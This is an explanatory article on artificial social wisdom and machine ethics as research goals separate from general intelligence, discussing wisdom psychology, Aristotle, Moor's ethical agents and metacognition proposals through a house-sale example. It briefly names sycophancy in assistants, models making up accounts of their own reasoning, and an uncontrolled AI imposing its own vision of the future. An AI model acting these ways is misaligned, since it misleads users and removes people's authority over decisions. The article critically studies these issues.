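# Artificial social wisdom and artificial ethics as research goals separate from general intelligence

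## What do social wisdom and ethics mean when the agent is a machine?

Research on artificial social wisdom aims to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that judge well when several people differ in their interests, knowledge and outlook. Research on artificial ethics aims to build systems whose conduct and reasoning are morally sound. Some researchers hold that AI systems will not gain either quality simply by becoming more intelligent, and that each therefore needs its own research. Artificial social wisdom has no settled name. It is part of artificial wisdom, the broader project of building systems that choose and weigh goals well and know the limits of their own judgement, and writers also discuss it as "wise AI" or "artificial practical wisdom". Artificial ethics is called "machine ethics" at least as often.

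The case for both research goals rests on how they differ from general intelligence, the ability to solve problems and reach goals across most domains. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that has this ability at human level or above. This definition doesn't specify which goals are worth reaching, so a system could in principle satisfy it while pursuing something trivial or harmful. In philosophy, the orthogonality thesis is the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

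Most of the systems at issue today are language models. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, which teaches it grammar, facts and a good deal about how people argue with, console and deceive one another. They then turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and behaves in chosen ways by training it on examples of good answers, on ratings that people or other models give its answers, and on tasks with checkable results, such as programming. A common fault of these assistants is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

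Suppose a user tells an assistant that her mother is getting old and the house has become too much for her, and asks how to persuade her brother, who refuses to sell it. An intelligent assistant can compare the cost of upkeep with that of residential care, explain how a sale would affect taxes and inheritance, guess at the brother's objections and draft a reply to each. All of this may be accurate and useful, but the user mentions her mother, who lives in the house, only as a reason for selling it, and an answer that keeps strictly to the question will not consider what the mother wants.

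### Psychological accounts of wisdom, and Aristotle's

Psychologists began to study wisdom seriously around 1980. The first large research programme, at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, treated wisdom as expert knowledge about the important and difficult matters of human life. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) describes the Berlin method. Participants read a few lines about a hard problem, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to move out of the family home immediately, and think aloud about what one could consider and do. Trained raters then score the answer on five criteria: factual knowledge, knowledge of how to proceed, awareness of how the problem fits into a person's whole life, tolerance of different values, and recognition and handling of uncertainty.

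In 1998 the psychologist Robert Sternberg proposed his balance theory of wisdom, which concerns the solution more than the thinking behind it. On this theory, a wise solution serves a common good by balancing one's own interests with other people's and those of the wider setting. It also balances short-term against long-term consequences, and the possible responses of adapting to a situation, changing it or leaving it.

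In July 2019 a group of wisdom researchers met in Toronto to see what the field could agree on. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, 2020) sets out the resulting common wisdom model, which defines wisdom as the morally grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving. Metacognition means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, for example noticing that one lacks the facts to decide. The kind that matters for wisdom is "perspectival" metacognition, which includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge and considering more than one point of view, according to the encyclopedia entry *Wisdom* (Grossmann, 2024).

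The oldest account by far is Aristotle's. He described practical wisdom, or phronesis, as the ability to see what a particular situation requires and to act on it for good ends. In *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021) try to bring the concept back into psychology and give it four functions. A person with phronesis notices which virtue a situation calls for and decides what to do when two virtues conflict, as mercy and justice may. They also bring their emotions into line with reasons, rather than suppressing them, and are guided by some general understanding of what it is to live well. No formula can determine the right action, because it depends on who is acting and on the particulars of the case.

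These accounts agree that wisdom appears in difficult and uncertain situations, involves attention to context, and includes some awareness of what one does not know. Scores on different wisdom tests seldom correlate above .30, which would normally mean that the tests measure different things. But Glück and Weststrate also interviewed people about a serious conflict and another difficult event in their lives, and had raters score the transcripts by the criteria of four wisdom models, including the Berlin model. Those ratings correlated at .70 to .80. Glück and Weststrate conclude that the measures differ more than the conceptions do. That seems plausible, though a reflective and articulate narrator might score well on all four sets of criteria, so part of the agreement might come from how people tell a story.

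The main disagreement is over whether good aims are part of wisdom. None of the five Berlin criteria directly scores the speaker's aims. Sternberg includes the common good in his definition, so he can deny that the well-educated leaders who planned genocides were wise, however brilliant they were. The common wisdom model is worded in a way that agrees with Sternberg, but it is unclear about where moral aspirations come from. Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, point out that Grossmann and colleagues sometimes say moral aspirations drive people to reflect on their own thinking, and sometimes say people need that reflection before they can have wise moral aspirations. It is hard to see how both could come first. Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020) replied in *A common model is essential for a cumulative science of wisdom* by clarifying what morality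 means in the model, but Kristjánsson and colleagues report that its first author himself considers the moral part underspecified.

Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness (deinotes), the ability to find the means to whatever goal one has. He considers cleverness praiseworthy when the goal is good and mere unscrupulousness when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but a person can be clever without being wise.

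Aristotle's account of where ultimate ends come from matters more for machines than for people. Psychologists often inherit David Hume's view that reasoning cannot determine ultimate ends, which come from desires that no deliberation produced. Kristjánsson and colleagues read Aristotle as denying this. On their reading, a child acquires its first desires uncritically through upbringing, and practical wisdom later reworks them into new desires that the adult holds for reasons. An engineer could build the skill of judging first and supply decent goals separately if the Humean view is right. But if Aristotle is right, the skill and the goals have to develop together, and a system trained only in the skill would be clever but not practically wise.

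Glück and Weststrate argue that a person probably needs a certain amount of intelligence to act wisely, but that more intelligence beyond that threshold is unlikely to bring more wisdom. This gives some support to the view that the two need separate research, although the argument is about human beings and applies to machines only by analogy.

### Social intelligence and social wisdom

Social intelligence is skill at reading and influencing people. It can serve good or bad ends, and it is in effect Aristotle's cleverness applied to other people. Social wisdom requires at least some of this skill, but the skill alone is not enough.

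The difference is clear if the user in the example is a skilled manipulator. She knows that her brother rarely visits and feels guilty about it, so she waits until the week after their mother has a fall, mentions the neighbours who found her, and then brings up the house. She has read her brother accurately, and her approach may well work. Perspective-taking means working out how a situation looks to someone else and giving that view due weight. She is very good at the first part but doesn't do the second. An assistant with only social intelligence could plan all of this for her.

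Studies of what people regard as wise behaviour suggest how a socially wise assistant would handle the request. Glück and Weststrate draw from them a rough sequence in which the wise person hears the people involved, considers ways to balance their interests, and then offers guidance, usually without telling anyone what to do. The assistant has heard from only one of the three parties, so it would need to find out what the mother wants, whether anyone has asked her, who owns the house, and what the brother is afraid of losing. It might raise steps that the family can undo, such as paid help at home or a trial stay elsewhere, before a sale that they cannot. It would also keep its confidence in line with its evidence. An assistant that pronounces the brother "in denial" based on two sentences from his sister is sycophantic and also badly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence does not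 match how often it is right.

In experiments that Glück and Weststrate review, people reasoned more wisely about a problem when they imagined it as someone else's than when they imagined it as their own. An adviser outside the family may therefore see something that the user cannot, provided that it does not simply adopt her view. The assistant should still be willing to help her make her case, because giving a brother true reasons for selling a house is an ordinary part of family life. Answering every such request with a list of everyone's feelings would be tiresome and would not make the assistant wiser.

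### Artificial ethics and Moor's four kinds of agent

Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, prefers the phrase "artificial ethics" to "machine ethics" because some future artificial agents may be bio-engineered, and calling them machines would be a stretch. The phrase covers two different questions. Torrance asks whether artificial agents could be moral agents, whose conduct is open to moral appraisal, and whether they could be moral patients, whose welfare others have to consider. Most of his paper concerns the second question. He imagines a robot gardener that shows every outward sign of distress when its owner mistreats it, and argues that whether she wrongs the robot depends largely on whether it can really suffer.

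One can study how a machine should behave without first deciding what people may owe it. For example, it makes sense to demand that an assistant not deceive people whether or not it can feel anything. As a research goal alongside general intelligence, artificial ethics is about the machine's conduct, and any obligations to machines are a separate subject with its own literature.

On conduct, the usual starting point is the philosopher James Moor's division of ethical agents into four kinds, which Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, restates:

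- An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is the robotic camel jockey in Qatar, which reduced the demand for enslaved boys to ride the camels.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design as fixed responses, usually for safety or security. A cash machine that checks the balance and limits withdrawals is one.
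- An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and resolve conflicts between principles in a way that fits the facts.
- A full ethical agent can do all this and also has the features that people usually attribute to one another, such as consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

A machine can be more than one kind of ethical agent, and Moor allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree. In the example of the house, any assistant is an ethical impact agent, since a family may sell or keep a home on its advice. A filter that blocks requests for help forging the mother's signature would also make it an implicit ethical agent. To be an explicit one, the assistant would have to recognise the mother's say in the matter as a consideration and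 weigh it against others, such as the strain on the daughter who looks after her.

Moor recommends aiming for explicit ethical agents, because full ethical agents were too ambitious a target, at least in 2007, and implicit ones too modest. He values explicit agents because they act from ethics and not merely according to it. More recent writers similarly distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. An assistant might tell the daughter to consult her mother merely because such advice is common in its training text. Changing the facts is one way to test this. If the mother has died, or has herself asked both children to sell, a competent adviser drops or changes the advice, while one that only performs may well repeat it.

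Moor rejects the objection that a machine without consciousness cannot do ethics. He replies that a chess program plays chess without being conscious, and that a machine needs only to get the right information and process it acceptably. The analogy is only partly convincing, because a chess game has an agreed result, whereas ethical judgement, as Moor himself says, is assessed by fuzzy standards that leave room for disagreement. He would therefore judge a machine chiefly by the justifications it gives. That test was reasonable in 2007, but it is weaker for language models, which have learned from vast quantities of human justification and can produce a persuasive one for almost any conclusion.

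Moor also points out that a robot might be perfectly competent to decide what a person should have for her next meal, and she would still, with good reason, want to decide for herself. Being competent to make a decision does not give the robot the authority to make it. The same applies to the mother. If she is of sound mind and owns the house, where she lives is her decision, even if her daughter, her son and the assistant all see her interests more clearly than she does.

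Ethics also adds something here that a sensible weighing of interests may not. A shrewd adviser would warn the daughter against lying to her brother about the state of the roof, because he would probably find out and the family would suffer. On most moral views, the lie would wrong him even if he never found out and everybody ended up better off. Strict consequentialists, who hold that only outcomes count, would disagree, so an assistant's designers must take some position.

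### Unsettled usage

Researchers have no agreed vocabulary for social wisdom and ethics, in people or in machines. Grossmann lists inconsistent terminology among the standing problems of wisdom research, and gives the example of the open question whether empathy is part of wisdom or distinct from it. Definitions of artificial wisdom also differ. Jeste and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond artificial intelligence*, require an artificially wise system to behave ethically, which makes artificial ethics part of artificial wisdom, but a system built only to the Berlin criteria could count as wise without that requirement. Moor uses "robot ethics", "machine ethics" and "computational ethics" as names for one subject and says he is not attached to any of them. Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether Moor's four kinds of ethical agent still fit, given the European Union's AI Act. Two research groups that both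 report progress on "wisdom" may therefore have built and tested quite different things, and readers can tell only by checking their definitions and test items.

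## Who proposed these goals, and why not leave them to general intelligence?

The people who first argued for artificial ethics as a field thought machines were starting to act on their own and somebody had to make sure they acted acceptably. They were not much concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Those who later proposed artificial wisdom were more often reacting to AGI. Some of them want wisdom to replace AGI as the goal of AI research, and others want wise systems, or wiser people, in place by the time AGI arrives.

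### The case for machine ethics

In the early 1990s, Peter Danielson was trying to develop "virtuous robots" for simulated games. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argued in *Why Machine Ethics?* that such work deserved to be a field. They begin with driverless trains, which were then running at airports and on the Copenhagen Metro. As a rail network grows more complex, a computer becomes more likely to face a choice in which every option hurts somebody, and the trains of 2006 could not represent that fact.

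Their argument starts from what makes a machine good. A good chess program wins games, and a good robotic vacuum cleaner cleans floors with little supervision, so a designer can judge each against its purpose. A robot with many purposes is harder to judge. For example, a stranger may need help while the robot is doing a task for its owner. Its designers must make engineering decisions that are also ethical ones: whether the robot should stop to help, whether the owner may choose that setting, and whether the robot should hand control to a human when all its options look harmful.

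Allen and colleagues argue that ordinary product safety is not enough for autonomous systems. When a toaster catches fire, nobody blames the toaster, though its designers may be at fault. Likewise, nobody would blame an autonomous system that did harm in ignorance, but that does not protect the people it harms. To minimise harm, the system has to recognise which of its options are harmful and choose accordingly.

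Allen and colleagues also doubt that engineers can solve the problem by examining the values they build in. Hundreds of engineers at different companies may contribute to one machine, and perhaps none of them fully understands how the whole machine will respond to a new situation. Designers cannot decide in advance how to handle a case they cannot foresee, so the machine needs some ability to assess the case itself.

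This argument has a gap, because a machine can avoid much harm without moral judgement. A train that brakes for anything on the track needs only a sensor and a rule, which makes it only an implicit ethical agent in Moor's terms. Moral judgement becomes necessary where harms conflict, or where people disagree about what counts as a harm. How often a machine meets such cases depends on how much freedom its owners give it, and they can choose to give it less. Allen and colleagues accept this, and say that if artificial moral agents turn out to have clear limits, people should rely less on autonomous systems and intervene more. Their case therefore depends on people letting machines act alone in varied situations. Assistants that browse, buy and write software for their users meet that condition far more often than the machines of 2006 did.

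The condition has nothing to do with general intelligence. Allen once drove from Texas to California and didn't use a particular credit card until he tried to buy petrol near the Pacific coast. The card company's computer flagged the purchase as suspicious and blocked it, and a human agent removed the block after hearing his explanation. The delay did little harm, but a medical system could do great harm by refusing someone a life-saving operation on similar grounds, and it would not need to be more intelligent than the card company's computer. The three authors disagree about whether a suitably programmed computer could have a mind, but they agree that one can work out how to make it behave acceptably without settling that question. They aim only at machines that act as if they were moral agents.

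They also saw ethics as compatible with progress in AI. They expected moral decision-making to let companies use machines in settings that would otherwise be too risky, and they dismissed the idea that advanced robots would enslave or exterminate people. They worried instead that engineers, who are good at building to a specification, had no specification for moral behaviour and could not write one alone. A 2005 symposium had already brought together several early attempts to build machines that make moral decisions. Michael and Susan Anderson, who were building such systems themselves, edited the collection with Chris Armen.

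### Wisdom as a better target than intelligence

Colin Allen, the philosopher among the three, was also one of the first to ask about wisdom. In *Wise machines?*, Allen and Wallach (2011) started from a quiz contest between human competitors and IBM's Watson computer. They observed that computers of the time provided plenty of information but lacked wisdom. They worried mainly that relying on such machines might harm students' education.

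In *Beyond artificial intelligence*, the psychiatrist Dilip Jeste and his colleagues argue that AI research has the wrong target. Five of the six authors worked in psychiatry at the University of California San Diego, and the sixth worked at IBM, which paid for part of the research. They reason that if the purpose of AI is to serve humanity, its builders should copy whichever human quality goes with well-being. IQ scores predict education, job performance, income and health, but people with high scores are not necessarily the happiest. Wisdom, by contrast, is associated with better physical and mental health, greater satisfaction with life, less loneliness and perhaps a longer life.

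Jeste and colleagues regard wisdom as a trait distinct from intelligence. Its components are emotional control, pro-social behaviour such as empathy and altruism, self-reflection, decisiveness, acceptance of uncertainty and of other outlooks, and giving good social advice. They offer two kinds of evidence for the distinction. The ability to solve unfamiliar problems declines from a person's twenties or thirties, whereas wisdom can increase until the eighties. Damage to certain regions of the brain can also reduce wisdom without reducing IQ. Their best-known example is Phineas Gage, the American railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848, but he died decades before anyone devised an IQ test, so the patients with frontotemporal dementia they also mention are better evidence.

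The argument from well-being is weaker than the argument that the two traits differ. The usual wisdom scales are self-reports, so contented people may simply rate themselves higher. The definition of wisdom also includes control of negative emotions, so we would expect wise people to feel better. More seriously, these findings concern the well-being of wise people themselves. Even if wise people are less lonely, it does not follow that consulting a wise machine makes people less lonely.

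Jeste and colleagues partly fill this gap by proposing a "wisdom coach", a system that would help a distressed user see an event differently and control their emotions. They cite randomised trials in which training programmes improved people's emotional regulation. If a machine could deliver such training, its users might gain the benefits of being wise, so the evidence supports a coach better than it supports a wise machine. They do not expect a machine to be truly wise, since they hold that only humans have consciousness, will and an understanding of other minds. A machine could still act on wise principles by learning from its mistakes while considering several perspectives, behaving compassionately, recognising people's emotions and helping them exercise good judgement.

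The existing systems they describe are modest. In a small trial, autistic children wore glasses that gave them cues about other people's emotions, and their social skills improved. In another experiment, a robot tried to improve a person's mood during a simulated wait in a queue. Lifting someone's mood is a social skill, but it is not obviously wise in every case. The daughter who wants to sell the house, for example, may feel uneasy because she has not asked her mother, and an assistant that soothed her would remove a useful feeling.

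They also propose a test modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. An evaluator puts questions, perhaps moral dilemmas, to a human and a machine by text, and the machine passes if the evaluator cannot reliably tell them apart. Allen and colleagues had already discussed a "Moral Turing Test", in which the interrogator compares descriptions of morally significant actions rather than conversations, and had noted that being indistinguishable from a human might be too low a standard. That objection is even stronger for wisdom because most people lack it. A machine could pass by answering as unwisely as the human, or fail because its answers were noticeably better.

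A paper in the journal *AI and Ethics* goes further than Jeste's group in rejecting AGI. According to the Global Compassion Coalition's *Coming Home* newsletter, its author argues that artificial practical wisdom, modelled on Aristotle's phronesis and grounded in compassion, is both easier to achieve than AGI and ethically sounder. The author's broad idea of suffering includes loss of autonomy and existential distress as well as physical harm. It draws on utilitarianism, Buddhist philosophy, Western psychology and the capability approach, which judges people's lives by what they are able to do and be. Mark Graves, research director of AI and Faith, argues similarly in its podcast *Teaching AI to Care* that practical wisdom and compassion should come before raw intelligence.

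The paper divides compassion into five components that its author considers learnable: recognising suffering, feeling for the sufferer, understanding that suffering is universal, tolerating the discomfort of witnessing it, and being motivated to act. A developer can train a model to recognise signs of suffering and respond helpfully, but feeling for someone and tolerating one's own discomfort seem to require an inner life. One could define these two by behaviour, so that a system counts as tolerating discomfort if it keeps addressing a frightened patient's question instead of hurrying to a cheerful answer. But then it only simulates part of compassion, and the author worries that simulated empathy in healthcare could manipulate patients as easily as help them.

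The claim that practical wisdom is easier to achieve than AGI also needs more support. Someone advising a family about a dying relative has to understand the illness, the relatives, their religion, what the hospital can offer and what the law permits, and nobody can list in advance what else will matter. Practical wisdom in Aristotle's sense, phronesis, also requires a general understanding of what it is to live well. A machine with all this would already be close to general intelligence. The author might restrict the aim to one area, such as palliative care, which looks more achievable but would give up much of what Aristotle meant.

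Compassion also gives less guidance than it seems to when several people are involved. The daughter is exhausted, her mother would grieve for her home, and her brother feels guilty. An assistant that responded only to the suffering it could see would side with the daughter, because she is the one talking to it.

### Making people wiser

Other proposals are less concerned with the machine's qualities. Karlan and Allen (2022), in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, argue for giving wisdom priority. Karlan explained to the University of Pittsburgh that a product can pass its tests for bias and safety and still cause harm. A reactionary government, for example, might use it to tighten control over its people. Designers who considered only the product could miss this danger, because nothing inside it would have to go wrong.

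In a project funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Allen is developing a framework for practical wisdom in human–machine interactions. The project treats people and intelligent machines as one system that should be wise as a whole. Feedback within that system can make people better or worse at acting ethically. The project also stresses that people often have to adjust a machine's behaviour on the spot while only partly understanding how it works. For example, a doctor may have to judge whether to trust a recommendation that does not seem to fit the patient. Improving the model would help her, but so would training her or changing what the screen shows.

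*Artificial Wisdom* takes this approach to its limit. It is a sequence of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, and it defines artificial wisdom as AI systems that substantially increase the amount of wisdom in the world. A system could qualify by being wise itself or by making its users wiser. The sequence gives two definitions of wisdom: thinking and planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors, and having good ultimate and intermediate goals.

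The two definitions are not equivalent. A tobacco company's planners might avoid every large error for fifty years while pursuing a bad goal, and they would be wise only under the definition that concerns planning. Defining artificial wisdom by its effects also means that examining a system cannot show whether it has any. A simple checklist program would have a great deal if it stopped governments from making disastrous decisions, while a model that gave excellent advice would have none if people ignored it. Defining wisdom this way is sensible for deciding where to spend money, but it gives an engineer little idea of what to build.

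The sequence describes several designs. One is a research organisation that breaks its work into explicit steps and gradually hands these to language models, keeping the reasoning in ordinary language so that people can check it. Another is a set of AI coaches. Users might write and share instructions for these, such as instructions for a coach that helps an organisation imagine how a plan could fail before acting on it. Developers might also train a coach on biographies to predict which ways of making decisions work for which people. A third design would forecast the consequences of decisions, including very small chances of catastrophe, but the sequence warns that AI agents with bad aims could use the same forecasts.

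The urgency comes from the orthogonality thesis. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, but even if it succeeds, people could intend something foolish. The sequence therefore considers every combination of having or lacking alignment and artificial wisdom. It concludes that wisdom improves the outcome in every case, unless the work takes too much effort away from alignment. The doubtful case is a wise system that nobody controls, which might guide people gently or might rebuild the world at once according to its own idea of the best future. Moor's distinction between competence and authority applies here. A system that imposed even an excellent future on people who objected would have good goals in one sense, but few people would call it socially wise.

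The first post was an entry for a 2024 essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, which supplied the definition about large-scale errors. A team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, has since worked on wise AI advisers. Academic interest has grown separately. *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), an opinion article, treats metacognition as central to the project, and *Positive Alignment* (2026), which concerns AI for human flourishing, cites Jeste's group. Few people work on these goals, and they use several names for the work and have no journal or regular conference of their own.

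### Four relations to general intelligence

The most useful distinction among the proposals is how they relate wisdom or ethics to general intelligence. Some would replace AGI as the goal, some would put wisdom before it, some would add ethics to whatever systems exist, and some would use AI to make humans wiser.

| Relation to general intelligence | Who proposes it | What researchers would have to do | What would count as success |
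|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it as the goal | *Beyond artificial intelligence*; the compassion paper in *AI and Ethics* | Model systems on human wisdom or compassion, and persuade developers to change course | Systems that benefit people without a race towards general ability |
| Come before it | *Artificial Wisdom* | Improve the judgement of people and systems that will shape advanced AI | Better decisions, made in time |
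| Be added to it | Allen and colleagues | Build moral decision-making into autonomous machines of any ability | Acceptable behaviour in cases that designers did not foresee |
| Help humans become wiser | Karlan and Allen; the coaches in *Beyond artificial intelligence* and *Artificial Wisdom* | Study people and machines together over time | People who judge better, perhaps even without the machine |

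Some proposals belong in more than one row. Jeste's group would replace intelligence with wisdom as the model for AI, but it also calls intelligence necessary for wisdom, so it cannot want developers to do without intelligence. Allen and colleagues wrote about autonomous machines in general, and their approach extends to AGI only because AGI would presumably be autonomous.

The differences affect what a researcher should do next. Someone who wants wisdom to come before AGI has a deadline, and may reasonably prefer a crude adviser that officials can use next year to a deep theory of practical wisdom that takes twenty years. Someone who wants to replace AGI as a goal has no such deadline, but faces a problem that no laboratory can solve, because companies would have to give up a goal they have spent heavily on. Adding ethics to existing systems is the most conventional engineering task of the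 four. It requires test cases, training methods and a way to decide which answers are right.

Research on making humans wiser would have to compare people who used an adviser for months with people who did not, and then see how both groups handled a problem by themselves. The adviser might help even if it had little judgement of its own, since a program that only asked the daughter "What does your mother want?" could improve her thinking. But an adviser that always remembered to consider the mother's wishes would give the daughter no practice in doing so, which is close to what Allen and Wallach feared for students. Building a wise machine and making people wiser are therefore separate goals, and achieving one may hinder the other.

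### Is general intelligence a poor goal?

Proposals to replace AGI assume that it is a poor goal, and the other proposals assume that it is at least incomplete. Whether these assumptions are true depends on what AGI means. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) examined the best-known definitions and found that each involves a choice about what is valuable, often an unacknowledged one.

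They start from the idea that "intelligent", like "healthy", is a "thick" concept, one that describes and evaluates at the same time. Calling behaviour intelligent partly praises it, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour deserves the praise. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, suggested asking a machine to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A system could pass the financial test and fail the domestic one, and nothing about intelligence itself determines which failure matters more. The daughter who looks after her mother does unpaid work, so a system could count as AGI under OpenAI's definition and be no help to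 her.

Definitions that look neutral also involve decisions about values, though these may be good decisions. In "Levels of AGI", Meredith Morris and colleagues aim to provide a common language for comparing systems. But they also want test tasks to reflect what people value besides money, and they reject Suleyman and Bhaskar's definition partly because it might make systems harder to align.

Two of the choices that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues identify bear directly on social wisdom. Most tests examine a single system working alone, so they do not measure how it behaves among people and other systems. Most definitions also follow what the authors call the instrumentality thesis, that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has and does not include judging which ends are worthwhile. The authors point out that one could also define intelligence to include the ability to question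 a goal and dissent from it. They leave open which kind of machine people should want.

This supports the complaint that AGI, as usually defined, leaves out much of what matters, but it does not show that wisdom is a better goal. Wisdom is at least as thick a concept as intelligence, and the proposals for it contain many value choices too. Jeste's group includes emotional control in its definition, the compassion paper makes suffering central, and the forum sequence focuses on humanity's long-term future. Someone who prized justice or loyalty above all of these would find each definition as partial as OpenAI's. Advocates of wisdom do have one advantage, which is that they usually state their values openly enough for others to dispute them.

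The critique also allows a defense of general intelligence. If the instrumentality thesis is only a choice, researchers could drop it, and a generally intelligent system would by definition be able to judge goals. Jeste and colleagues describe AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities. These surely include self-reflection and considering other perspectives, so AGI in their sense would have much of what they call wisdom. They could answer that empathy and emotional control are not purely cognitive. But they also say that a machine would only act on wise principles without truly being wise, and it is hard to see why a system with every human cognitive ability couldn't act on them.

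Another version of the reply keeps the usual definition of intelligence. It holds that a capable agent will look further ahead, consider the people it affects and avoid irreversible losses, because this helps it achieve almost any goal. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) rejects this view, on which wisdom is just intelligence with more computing power and better data. The view does explain some wise-looking behaviour. An assistant trying to get the house sold would have reason to ask what the mother wants, since she might block the sale, but it would not have that reason if she were too ill to object.

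There is also a practical reason to wait. In "The Bitter Lesson", an essay that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that researchers who build human-like processes into AI tend to get worse results than those who use general methods and more computation. If that holds for wisdom, Jeste's plan to base systems on the neurobiology of wise humans could be obsolete before anyone finished it. Language models partly support this argument, since they acquired much of their knowledge of human relationships from general training on text. However, general methods need a measure of success to optimise. The rules of chess determine who has won, but someone has to decide what makes one answer to the daughter better than another, and research on wisdom would largely have to provide that standard.

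Even a general system that could give wise advice might not do so unless asked. It could presumably also write excellent advice for the manipulative daughter who wants to exploit her brother's guilt. Which it offers by default would depend on its training and instructions, and therefore on how much weight its developers decide to give people who are not in the conversation. If general intelligence does supply the skill, researchers will work less on producing it and more on those decisions, including who should have a say in them.

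## What would a machine need in order to judge well among people?

The most detailed technical answer so far is *Imagining and building wise machines*, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. Its eleven authors are psychologists and computer scientists, led by Samuel Johnson and Igor Grossmann of the University of Waterloo. They think wisdom is for handling problems that calculation can't solve, and that wise people do this largely by supervising their own thinking. In their view, AI systems already have many ways of producing an answer but are weak at deciding which to trust.

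### Problems that resist calculation

Johnson and colleagues call a problem intractable when analytic methods such as optimisation do not work on it. They list seven ways this can happen, and the daughter who wants her mother's house sold may face all seven.

| Kind of problem | Why calculation fails | In the case of the house |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values at stake have no common scale | The mother's love of her home against the daughter's exhaustion |
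| Transformative | The outcome may change what people want | After a year in residential care, the mother might prefer it |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the possible outcomes | Something may happen that no one in the family has thought of |
| Chaotic | Small differences at the start have large effects | A neighbour does or doesn't call on the evening of a fall |
| Non-stationary | The underlying process keeps changing | The mother's health is declining, so last winter is a poor guide to the next |
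| Out-of-distribution | The situation is far from past experience | Nobody in the family has looked after a frail parent before |
| Computationally explosive | Finding the best answer would take too much computing | Every combination of carers, dates, loans and living arrangements |

More computing power would deal only with the difficulty in the last row. Better information would help with several of the others and would sometimes resolve them. For example, if the mother has privately wanted to move for a year, little is left to decide, but no analysis of the daughter's message could have revealed her wish.

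### Choosing among rules of thumb

People approach such problems with what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, which produce a possible answer to the problem itself. Many are heuristics, rules of thumb that use only a few pieces of information. In unfamiliar situations a heuristic can work better than an elaborate analysis, because the analysis may fit details of past cases that will not recur. People also imagine how a situation came about and how it might unfold, and they use formal procedures, such as scoring an older person's risk of falling.

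These strategies often disagree. The daughter may have heard that old people do best in their own homes, and also that families always leave these decisions too late. Someone has to check that each strategy has the facts it needs, choose between strategies that conflict, and reject a result that makes no sense. Johnson and colleagues call these processes input-seeking, conflict resolution and outcome monitoring. Metacognitive strategies carry them out, and the article names six:

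- Intellectual humility is awareness of what one does and does not know.
- Scenario flexibility means considering the different ways in which events could unfold.
- Context adaptability means noticing what makes a situation like or unlike others.
- Perspective seeking draws on several people's points of view.
- Epistemic deference is a willingness to rely on someone else's expertise.
- Viewpoint balancing recognises interests that conflict and tries to integrate them.

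Suppose the assistant starts from the rule that old people do best at home. Intellectual humility would mean remembering that it has heard only from the daughter. Perspective seeking might lead it to suggest that the daughter ask her mother what she would miss and what frightens her, before an estate agent visits. The rule suits someone who can climb the stairs and has a neighbour with a key, so context adaptability would mean checking whether both are true of the mother. An occupational therapist who has watched her use the stairs knows more about her safety than the assistant does, so the assistant should defer to the therapist on that. Scenario flexibility would include imagining the family a year after a sale, with the mother miserable and no house to go back to. The assistant would also check its plan against all three people's interests and the mother's right to decide where she lives.

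The six strategies also limit one another. In one of the article's examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. Before adopting his view, she considers whether something unusual about the patient limits how far his knowledge applies. An assistant that could only defer would skip this check and accept whatever the last expert said.

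Viewpoint balancing is the least specified of the six strategies. Its definition leaves open how much a mother's wish to stay should count against a daughter's lost sleep, and two assistants could apply all six and still recommend opposite things. Johnson and colleagues accept that wisdom also involves concern for others, and suggest that this concern may benefit even selfish people when they deal with the same partners repeatedly or care about their reputations. That reason is weak for an assistant, because it may never deal with the mother and she may never learn that it had a part in the sale.

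### Four expected gains

Johnson and colleagues expect wise metacognition to improve AI systems in four respects: robustness, explainability, cooperation and safety.

A system lacks robustness if it gives very different answers to similar questions, errs consistently in one direction, or does worse on anything new. A system that monitored itself could detect that it had advised two similar families differently for no good reason, check whether its training data left out some kinds of family, and lower its confidence in unfamiliar cases. This would be hard, because a system trained on skewed data would have to find the skew using what it learned from that data.

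The argument about explainability depends on an unsettled question in psychology, which is whether people who explain a decision are reporting conscious thoughts that guided it or inferring a plausible reason from what they did, as an observer would. If they are reporting such thoughts, better metacognition should produce more accurate explanations. If they are only inferring reasons, Johnson and colleagues hope for no more than useful reconstructions, though these can still matter because a stated reason constrains what a person does next. They also cite evidence that language models currently make up explanations of their own reasoning.

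Cooperation requires agents to understand one another, judge which information to believe, and make promises that others can rely on. Even young children judge informants by their past accuracy and conflicts of interest. Similarly, the brother would be right to ask who typed the question before accepting an assistant's advice as neutral. Human promises are credible partly because breaking them brings guilt, shame and a bad reputation. An AI system may face none of these consequences, and a wise one would have to take into account that its partners cannot count on them.

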